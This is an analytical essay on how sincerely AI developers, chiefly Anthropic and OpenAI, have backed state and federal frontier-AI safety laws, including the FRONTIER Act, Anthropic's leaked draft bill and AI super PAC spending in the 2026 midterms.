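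The Massachusetts evaluations would still impose burdens on Anthropic that its voluntary practices do not. Anthropic could no longer choose when to invite outside evaluators or stop inviting them in a difficult year, and an evaluator could publicly contradict its account of a new model's safety. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals could have supported a compliance audit alone.

As of early December 2026, the outcome is uncertain. The House passed its version of the economic development bill without any AI provisions (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from both chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July, and the bill will expire if they don't finish by 5 January.

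### Which endorsements came early?

The table applies the tests of timing and cost to each endorsement.

| Endorsement | Stage of the bill | New burden on the endorser |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on SB 1047, August 2024 | A week before passage, with the governor undecided | Moderate, after amendments that it had requested |
| Musk on SB 1047, August 2024 | Two days before the Assembly vote | Considerable for xAI |
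| Anthropic on SB 53, September 2025 | Days before the final votes | Slight, by its own account |
| Anthropic and OpenAI on RAISE, December 2025 | At signing | Slight |
| Anthropic and OpenAI on SB 315, spring 2026 | Before passage | A yearly compliance audit |
| Anthropic on Massachusetts, July 2026 | Before the Senate vote | Frequent public evaluations by outsiders |

Over time, Anthropic endorsed bills earlier, and the bills it endorsed demanded more of it. One policy team with one strategy probably produced most of the five endorsements, so they are not independent evidence. But a company that was only pretending to support regulation could have stopped at each stricter bill, and Anthropic hasn't stopped so far. Its support was weakest in New York, where it criticised the strong version of the bill and praised the weak one.

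OpenAI moved too, from outright opposition in 2024 to support for a compulsory audit in 2026. It has accepted rules as they became politically likely and resisted each attempt to go beyond the latest settlement. This pattern fits either a company that prefers predictable, moderate rules or one that gives way only when it must. The CSIS comparison found that the heaviest state proposals failed while laws resembling industry practice passed, so a company could have endorsed every successful bill before Illinois's without changing much of what it did.

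Google, Meta and Microsoft have not endorsed any of the five bills while its outcome was undecided. As in the earlier calculation, this counts against them more than praise for SB 53 counts in Anthropic's favour. The inference is weakest for Microsoft, which has publicly objected the least. Musk supported SB 1047, but neither he nor xAI took a prominent part in the campaigns for the later bills.

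None of the laws passed so far lets a state stop a model's release or limit the pace of development, and the Massachusetts provisions wouldn't either. Even Anthropic's most demanding endorsement therefore goes only as far as third-party audits on the ladder of positions. In November 2026 Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, proposed going further. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, reports that his plan would require outside oversight, cap recursive self-improvement and give California emergency authority to shut down AI systems. A developer that endorsed those powers now, before the legislature had voted on a bill containing them, would be accepting limits that no state has yet imposed.

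## What have the developers asked Congress to pass or to block?

Congress can override state safety laws. A developer can therefore accept audits in Illinois and then ask Congress to override the Illinois law, so its requests in Washington help to show whether it meant its endorsements of state laws.

### The attempt to freeze state laws

In 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, the closest Congress has come to a broad ban on them, but the Senate struck it out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the moratorium exempted state laws that made AI easier to build or use, and that legislators tried a five-year compromise before giving up.

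Anthropic opposed the moratorium while it was still before the Senate. The moratorium would have removed state duties without creating federal ones, so a company that opposed all regulation had reason to welcome it. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Dario Amodei argued for a national transparency standard instead of the moratorium. He pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies, but that no federal statute required them to.

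This is stronger evidence of support for binding rules than Anthropic's endorsement of California's SB 53 that September, because a company that didn't support such rules would have been giving up a real benefit. The five-year compromise suggests that the moratorium's backers still hoped to save part of it, although the Senate's vote of 99 to 1 makes it look doomed in hindsight.

In a December 2026 reply to a critic, Amodei said that Anthropic had fought several attempts at preemption in 2025 and 2026, mostly in private. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, carries the reply in translation. Outsiders cannot check most of the private work.

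Calling for federal regulation in general, as OpenAI had done since 2024, did not commit a developer to supporting or opposing the moratorium, because the moratorium contained no federal safety duties.

### From a House draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues later introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it went to two House committees on 23 July as H.R. 9925.

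The bill sorts developers into three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it did.

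The third tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers in this tier must also hire an independent verification organisation, which judges whether their precautions are good enough. Affiliates count towards the totals, so SpaceX's revenue would help bring xAI into this tier.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model should bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the model passes a simple version of the test. If the chance is 5%, the expected damage is $25 billion and the model fails. Honest experts could easily disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 5%, so it matters a lot who assesses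 the risk.

The bill therefore puts a new Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of licensing the assessors. Applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry. An assessor can lose its licence if a model it approved proves inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and the developer ignored its advice. It must report at least every six months, and its work includes models that the developer uses only internally. However, licensed assessors are immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless one mainly risks losing its licence.

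Breaking these duties could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, or about 22% of annual revenue for a company that had just entered the top tier. The maximum fine under California's law is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that its main duties cover. Fines as large as the federal bill's could outweigh the gain from racing in the first payoff table, but only where racing means skipping a duty in the Act.

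Its strongest provision lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's release, development or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This puts the bill on the fifth rung of the ladder of positions, above every state law passed so far. However, this emergency power doesn't require developers to get approval before each release.

### Would the FRONTIER Act raise the standard or cap it?

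The FRONTIER Act forbids states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. The official summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws.

The FRONTIER Act compares well with the strictest state duties it would remove. Illinois requires only a check that developers follow their own safety guidelines, whereas the Act would also have a licensed assessor judge whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate. It would match New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while the June draft had allowed 15 days.

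The FRONTIER Act is closer in strictness to Massachusetts's pending bill, which would require at least three evaluations a year rather than the Act's two, but would not let the state halt a model. A developer that asked Congress to pass the Act as written would be asking for more regulation than it faces today, and for an end to the states' attempts to go further.

Two changes between June and July could make the ceiling more harmful over time. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, but the official summary of the FRONTIER Act includes no expiry date. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better methods let developers build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, only Congress could bring it under the Act.

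The definition of catastrophic risk also became narrower. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers only a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The June draft did not require the harm to come from one incident. Under the Act, a hundred cyberattacks that each caused $50 million in damage would not meet the definition, even though the damage would total $5 billion.

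### A bill that any developer could endorse

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes all six sponsors and no company. The lack of company quotes is poor evidence of what Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI thinks of the bill, since sponsors choose whom to quote. An endorsement from any of these companies would be much stronger evidence of support for binding regulation than another call for a national framework, because the bill specifies the duties, the fines and the official who enforces them.

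In Massachusetts, OpenAI opposed frequent evaluations of models and said it wanted independent assessments handled federally, as the FRONTIER Act would do. If OpenAI backs the bill's licensed assessors and six-monthly reports, its objection in Massachusetts was mostly about which government should be in charge, but if it asks Congress for only a yearly compliance audit, it objected to the duty itself.

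So far, developers and the White House have agreed more easily on promises than on legislation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump on 29 September. Earlier that month, Trump had called AI safety warnings a "hoax", and Republican senators had blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September.

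Signing such an accord hardly shows whether a company wants a binding law. A company could sign while it waits for one, or because it hopes a voluntary agreement will make a law seem unnecessary.

### Anthropic's framework and the draft that leaked

Anthropic published a federal proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, in June. According to a wire report in the Miami Herald, the company asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, and not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Part of Anthropic's announcement survives in a repost titled *Anthropic being a good citizen or pushing ideology?*. In it, Anthropic went beyond California's and New York's laws by asking for regular risk reports and independent evaluators, and said that preemption of state laws "should be surgical".

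On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), written for the AI policy publication Transformer, compares it with the FRONTIER Act.

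The table compares the two House texts with Anthropic's two. A dash means that the accounts named here do not settle the point.

| | House draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Main duties fall on large developers, defined much as in state law | Three tiers, by computing power, revenue and AI spending | Frontier developers | – |
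| Audits | Every six months, covering compliance and adequacy | Yearly compliance audit, plus six-monthly assessments for the largest | At least one qualified independent evaluator | Independent evaluators assess models and practices |
| Who licenses the auditors | The federal government | Commerce, for the six-monthly assessors only | – | Nobody: evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Power to block a model | No emergency power among its main provisions | Commerce can suspend a model, and the developer can then challenge the order | Yes, linked to tests and audits | Commerce must first persuade a federal court |
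| Rulemaking | Commerce can write rules to implement the law | Commerce sets minimum standards and reviews them yearly | – | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | – | – |
| State law | Three-year bar on laws that specifically regulate model development | Bars new state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Displaced only where the federal law covers the same safety function | Similar to the FRONTIER Act, plus a bar on state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

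Under the leaked draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

Critics called the draft's thresholds too high, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers. Both also give evaluators 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent risk. The important differences, which make the draft weaker, are in who may stop a model, who checks the evaluators, and whether anyone can update the rules.

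### Stopping a model before or after the argument

Both texts require an evaluator to tell the Commerce Department within three days if it concludes that a model already on sale poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending the model, effective as soon as the developer received it. The Secretary would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip both if the danger was too imminent. The order would lapse after 45 days. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, for 90 days at a time. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

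Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to prepare a case separate from the evaluator's findings and take it to a federal judge. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The model could stay on sale until the judge acted.

The draft also required the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the non-profit that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

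If a model is worth $200 million a month to its developer and users, and has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion in damage during that month, blocking it for the month would cost $200 million, while leaving it available would cost $500 million in expected damage. A judge who followed the draft's instruction literally would weigh only the $200 million. In practice the judge would still consider the danger, because they would have to find an imminent risk of disaster before reaching that step. But the developer's lawyers could cite the instruction to argue against an order, and the government's lawyers would have nothing comparable in the text to cite in reply.

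Hashim reports that Anthropic's proposed bar on state action would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the bar would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than it is now. States have begun trying to restrict AI developers. Lau and colleagues mention Florida's attempt to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

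This part of the draft would have protected OpenAI, Google and every other developer as much as Anthropic. It therefore fits poorly with the theory that companies seek rules to raise their rivals' costs, and better with the industry's shared interest in keeping its models on the market.

### Evaluators who certify themselves

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, objected that the draft did not require auditors to be licensed. He predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft forbade developers to make an evaluator's pay depend on its findings, but even an evaluator with a fixed fee has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again. Developers also choose and pay their assessors under the FRONTIER Act, which creates the same problem, but a lenient assessor may lose its licence.

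Hashim also criticised the draft for never allowing Commerce to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would have displaced state law, only a new act of Congress could have tightened the rules. This contradicts Anthropic's statement about SB 53 thirteen months earlier that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed".

The draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim praised its security requirements for developers and its provisions on models that escape containment and on using AI to automate AI research. A company that wanted no binding rules would have had little reason to add these measures.

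### What Anthropic said in reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contains most of his reply. Cimino said the draft put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic would like in law.

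Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was not precise enough. Anthropic would clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also gave a political reason for including any preemption, saying that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that doesn't restrain state or federal regulation. If he is right, even a company that wanted the strictest possible law might have to offer those members some preemption.

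He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse, but that the standard of proof should not be so high that nobody uses the power. He compared this to how the government deals with urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals.

Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because those dangers are limited, while a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He also pointed out that in a workplace emergency the government can get a temporary court order before notifying the employer. He thinks the government should be able to take a dangerous model down and argue about it afterwards. An explicit promise of rapid court orders would have answered much of this objection while still leaving the decision to a judge.

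Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the thresholds for catastrophic harm from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz replied that the thresholds had always been a compromise with industry and that the balance of political power had since changed.

Amodei went further in his December reply, taking responsibility for two mistakes: the team had packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and its preemption was too broad. He had not read it, because he did not regard it as a serious attempt to pass a law. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that, by his account, the team went beyond the work he had intended.

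He also denied that Anthropic advocates one thing in public and another in private, saying the company has always asked for what its frameworks and essays describe. That is hard to reconcile with his admission about preemption, since the June framework had called for preemption to be surgical. The drafting may have been careless, with no intent to deceive. But congressional staff would have had no way of knowing that the company's chief executive had not read the text they received.

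### What a private draft adds to a public endorsement

A company has less reason to posture in a confidential draft than in a public endorsement, because the draft cannot improve its reputation in the same way. In a draft, the company also has to settle details that it can leave out of an endorsement, such as who carries the burden of proof.

But a private draft is also written for an audience, so it may be an opening offer or a guess at what a Republican Congress would accept. Mowshowitz acknowledges that a draft bill is a request and not a company's ideal law. He objects that Anthropic was still willing to offer these terms as a starting point as late as September.

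The draft is better evidence of how strict a law Anthropic wants than of whether it wants one. A company that opposed all binding rules could have sent Congress nothing, or a bill that only overrode state laws. Anthropic's draft would have required outside evaluation of the company's own models, but a company hoping to prevent the FRONTIER Act might have offered that too.

In a hypothetical group of 100 companies that support regulation, 50 want the strictest law that could pass and 50 would prefer a moderate one. If 20% of the strict group and 60% of the moderate group would circulate a draft like this, 40 companies do so, and 10 of them want the strictest law. An observer who sees the draft should therefore lower the probability that the company wants the strictest law from 50% to 25%. The percentages are invented, and anyone who believes Amodei's account of a rushed job would bring the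 20% and the 60% closer together.

The closest precedent for Anthropic's draft is Philip Morris's 2001 white paper, which opposed any power to ban cigarettes. Anthropic's draft did not go as far, since it allowed a court to remove a model, but it was most cautious about the power to ban a product.

The leak also makes Anthropic look worse than rivals whose private drafts nobody has published. Developers send Congress comments in private. Semafor reported that frontier labs and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff feedback on an unpublished bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks by Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. A fair comparison would require knowing what each lab said.

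Part of what Anthropic said about a Senate bill became public. According to Newsquawk, a news service relaying reporting by Punchbowl, disagreements with Anthropic put the senators' agreement on hold. Anthropic wanted compulsory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek orders against developers. If the report is accurate, Anthropic's caution about blocking powers was deliberate, and it pressed for a stricter disclosure rule at some risk to a bill it could have accepted as it stood.

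### Fear of the administration, or of losing sales?

In June, the Commerce Department's export controls took Anthropic's Fable model off the market. LawAI described the controls as a de facto licensing regime and concluded that Congress urgently needed to pass a proper framework. Anthropic had also clashed with the Pentagon. Amodei attributes some of the hostility from parts of the government to the company's campaign for regulation.

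Hashim and Mowshowitz both think the experience shaped the draft. Hashim called the draft the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. A sincere supporter of regulation could reasonably worry about giving such an administration more power. An official who can suspend a model at will might threaten to do so because a company refused a military contract or supported candidates the official opposes.

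Amodei also argues that having to explain its decisions to a judge may make an agency more careful and, in practice, stricter. An agency with unlimited power over releases never has to develop a rigorous procedure, he says, so it may become lax about what it approves. The argument is plausible for routine approvals, which an agency might otherwise grant with little scrutiny. It is less persuasive for emergencies, where a slow decision can do great harm, and the FRONTIER Act would already make the Secretary justify an order at a hearing and in court.

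Fear of the administration explains the need for a court order well. It can also explain why the draft gave Commerce so little power to write rules, because a hostile department could write them to hurt one company. It can partly explain the self-certified evaluators too, since a department that licensed evaluators could approve only the ones it favored.

But fear of the federal government doesn't explain why the draft would also have stopped the states from suspending a model, since California and Massachusetts had not targeted Anthropic. Congress could also set standards for evaluators without putting them under the Commerce Department's control, by writing the standards into the law itself. The Massachusetts Senate did this with its rules on evaluators' financial independence, in a bill that Anthropic supported.

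The draft would also have done little to prevent Commerce's action against Fable in June. Cimino said that the draft left the government's export controls and other national security powers in place, so Commerce could presumably have acted in the same way. A company mainly afraid of arbitrary orders might have been expected to ask for limits on those powers, or for shorter emergency orders with automatic review by a judge.

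Commercial interest could explain the parts of the draft that fear does not. A suspended model earns nothing, whichever government suspends it, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it circulated the draft. A uniform national rule would also have spared it from defending its models in many state courts. Most likely, fear of the administration explains much of the weakness of the federal blocking power, and commercial interest better explains the limits on the states. If Anthropic keeps Cimino's promise to give the states a larger role, that would partly correct those limits.

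### A promise that Congress can test

In his December reply, Amodei committed Anthropic to supporting compulsory tests and audits, access for evaluators similar to an employee's, the power to block unsafe models, and the waiting periods from his essays on slowing AI development. He also said federal law should mainly set minimum requirements rather than maximum ones. 凤凰网 reports that he expects to be personally involved in state and federal legislation in the coming months.

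He made these commitments after seven weeks of criticism, and Anthropic has not yet given up anything for them. But they are specific enough to check. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is a ceiling, which states may not exceed. A company that held Amodei's stated position would ask the sponsors to make it a floor, which states could exceed, even though that might lose Republican votes and would leave Anthropic subject to stricter state laws. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and every developer will have another chance to say which parts it would keep.

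## What does the election money show about the developers behind it?

If the FRONTIER Act lapses in January, its sponsors will have to persuade the Congress elected in November 2026. Democrats won control of that Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

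The earlier example of a costly signal was paying to elect legislators who favour strict audits. The actual election money is harder to interpret because much of it came from executives and investors, not companies, and it passed through several groups before it was spent on advertisements.

### How the money travels

A super PAC must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but a 501(c)(4) non-profit does not have to name most of its donors. If the non-profit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the non-profit as the donor, so outsiders usually cannot trace the money further back.

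Leading the Future is a super PAC, so its donors are public. They include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Leading the Future mainly passes money to other super PACs, which run the ads. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that the group had paid out about $52 million by the start of November. Of this, $20 million went to Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which targets Republicans. Another $3 million went to a state-level committee in Florida, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

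Its rival, Public First, raises most of its money through Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) non-profit founded by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. By Koltai's count, the non-profit has given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC, which backs Republicans, and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC.

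Those gifts add up to $24.3 million. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic gave it another $20 million in July. So about a quarter of its known fundraising reached its super PACs, and it does not have to report to the FEC how it spent the rest. Anthropic disclosed its own gifts. Carson said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had also given, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). The network, which wants more transparency from AI developers, therefore discloses less about its own donors than its opponent does.

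Meta's money is the easiest to attribute, because the company gives it directly. According to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, Meta funds super PACs that aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and it funds another with Google that focuses on the California legislature. Totals for House and Senate races leave out this state spending. The spending clearly reflects what Meta wants, but that may have little to do with frontier models, since a friendly legislator could also help Meta with state bills on privacy and child safety.

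### Did Leading the Future raise $125 million?

Koltai reports that Leading the Future received $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, but these donors' reported gifts total $75 million. Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026). Shaw notes that the network's filings for the year showed only slightly more than this combined $50 million, although the network claimed to have raised $125 million. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. The gifts that Gage lists also add up to $75 million.

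Leading the Future's spending supports the lower figure, $75 million. After spending $52 million, the group would have had about $23 million left if it had raised $75 million, and about $73 million if it had raised $125 million. Stan reports that it finished the election with just over $20 million. The $125 million may include pledges that donors had not yet paid, or gifts to affiliated groups that do not report them.

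The Brockmans' $25 million is a third of $75 million but only a fifth of $125 million, so their share of Leading the Future's money depends on which figure is used. The Campaign Legal Center's estimate that the AI industry gave more than $180 million before the midterms may include the higher figure, since its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) uses that figure for Leading the Future.

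Adding a network's donations to its spending also overstates the total. The researcher Molly White warns in *Tech Influence Watch* that contributions, money in committees' accounts and spending on elections are the same money at three stages.

### Two companies in Delaware

On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission were hiding whom they paid. By then Think Big had paid more than $6.4 million, 96.8% of its disbursements, to a new company, Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid more than $4.1 million, 94.4% of its disbursements, to another, Summit Ridge Media Group. The Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* says the two companies were formed on the same day and appear to exist only on paper. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding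 Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that both are registered in Delaware and give mail centres as their addresses.

The super PACs reported buying a wide range of services from these two companies. The Campaign Legal Center believes that established firms did the work and that the law required the super PACs to name them. More than $30 million had gone through the two companies by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. The FEC has not ruled on the complaint because it lacks a quorum.

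The complaint concerns the people who received the money, and even if it is correct, the Brockmans' gifts were properly disclosed. The Campaign Legal Center suggests that political consultants, who usually work for one party, may not want clients to know that they helped a group that funds both. That motive is unflattering but fairly ordinary, and this kind of secrecy is little evidence of whether the donors want binding rules.

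### Anthropic's $40 million

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action. It said vast sums had gone to organisations opposing AI safeguards, and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". It said the group would support policies including transparency rules for frontier developers and export controls on chips, and would oppose preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards.

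The announcement did not mention any restriction on the money. On the same day, Bloomberg Government reported the gift under the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). In July CNBC reported, citing a spokesman for the group, that the group could use Anthropic's money only to educate the public about AI policy. When Anthropic gave its second $20 million later that month, it stated that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026).

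The restriction makes less difference than it appears to, because a restricted gift frees the recipient's other money for elections. Suppose a non-profit has $40 million from other donors and always divides its budget equally between education and elections, so it would spend $20 million on each. If a company then gives it $20 million for education only, its budget rises to $60 million and it can spend $30 million on each. It uses the company's whole gift for education and still has $10 million more for elections than before.

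It is unclear whether that happened at Public First Action. The group said it had raised $80 million by June, and $60 million of that came from donors other than Anthropic. This was more than twice the $24.3 million the group gave to its super PACs, so it could easily have kept to Anthropic's condition. It might also have spent just as much on elections without Anthropic's money.

Anthropic's staff gave money without that restriction. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Anthropic's staff therefore helped pay for election advertising.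 The company itself paid for advocacy, which may have freed up other donors' money for elections.

Anthropic's gift is still evidence of what it wants, because a developer that opposed binding rules would be acting against its own aims by paying a group to make them more likely. The gift was also more than five times what the company had reported spending on federal lobbying up to June. But it was less than 0.01% of the company's value, which the Campaign Legal Center put at close to $1 trillion in September. A company of that size could afford to spend $40 million on its reputation alone, especially just before selling shares to the public.

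### When does an executive's gift count as the company's?

OpenAI is not among the large donors that the Leading the Future network has reported, although the campaign group QuitGPT claims on its website *Bleeding the Future* that "ChatGPT & Palantir built a SuperPAC". The Brockmans gave their own money. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir, also gave to the network.

If their gifts counted as OpenAI's, Amodei's would also have to count as Anthropic's. Gifts from ordinary staff would be even harder to attribute. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First PAC, so if every employee's gift counted as the employer's, OpenAI would have financed both sides.

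A political gift is better evidence of a company's position when the donor has more control over that position. Zuckerberg controls Meta and Musk controls SpaceX, so a gift from either man would be nearly as informative as one from his company. Amodei runs Anthropic, and he and his co-founders hold a narrow majority of the votes on most matters. Brockman co-founded OpenAI and is its president, but he answers to a board that the OpenAI Foundation appoints, and Sam Altman is the chief executive.

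Suppose, again using invented percentages, that an observer starts with a 30% chance that OpenAI supports collective regulation. If OpenAI itself had funded Leading the Future, and 5% of supporters and 40% of non-supporters would do so, the estimate would fall to about 5%. A president's private gift should lower it less, because presidents sometimes disagree with their companies. If 20% of supporters and 40% of non-supporters would have a president who gave this money, the estimate falls only to about 18%.

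OpenAI's own conduct can narrow the gap between those two estimates. Leading the Future wants a single national framework. It opposed the stricter version of New York's RAISE Act, but one of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, told CNBC that it supports the final version. OpenAI took a similar position when it pressed the governor to match California's law and not exceed it. But OpenAI also endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois before the legislature had passed them, which it probably wouldn't have done if it simply shared the views of the Leading the Future donors most hostile to regulation.

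In early October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated this as an admission of failure. A person could judge that the spending had failed whether or not they shared the donors' aims. In a Politico interview at about the same time, Altman said that a gap remained between OpenAI and Anthropic on regulation, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. That is better evidence of a real disagreement because it concerns policy, but it does not show which rules OpenAI would accept.

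### The contest in New York's 12th district

The networks spent most heavily on the Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat of Jerry Nadler, a retiring congressman. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author and a former Palantir employee, entered the race in October 2025. The district is so strongly Democratic that the primary winner was likely to take the seat.

Think Big began attacking him early, arguing in one advertisement that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation. By April the industry had spent more than $2.4 million against him, and Public First's committees had begun spending to support him. Chris Larsen, a billionaire cryptocurrency investor, founded another super PAC, You Can Push Back, which spent $3.3 million to support him.

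Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety, but Leading the Future had not targeted him. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Published totals for the race range from about $21 million to more than $29 million, mainly because they count different groups.

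| Source | Groups counted | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First | – | – | $21.3 million |
| Stan | Leading the Future and Public First | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | About $23 million |
| Rogelberg | Leading the Future and all AI super PACs that favour safety rules | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million |
| WYSU | All AI and technology groups | – | – | Over $29 million |

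The lowest figure comes from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). WYSU separately gives a total of more than $23 million for groups linked to the two companies, which agrees with Stan's figures.

Most of the difference between the $15 million and $19 million figures for Bores comes from Larsen's super PAC, whose $3.3 million brings Public First's $15 million to $18.3 million. A smaller group called Dream NYC, which Gage says drew on staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, could account for the rest.

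The remaining $2 million in WYSU's total may have come from other technology groups that opposed Bores. That would bring the spending against him to about $10 million, and Bores said his opponents had spent more than that. Sledge's total is about $2 million lower than Stan's for the same two networks. Different cut-off dates or different treatment of amended filings could explain the gap, but neither article gives the reason.

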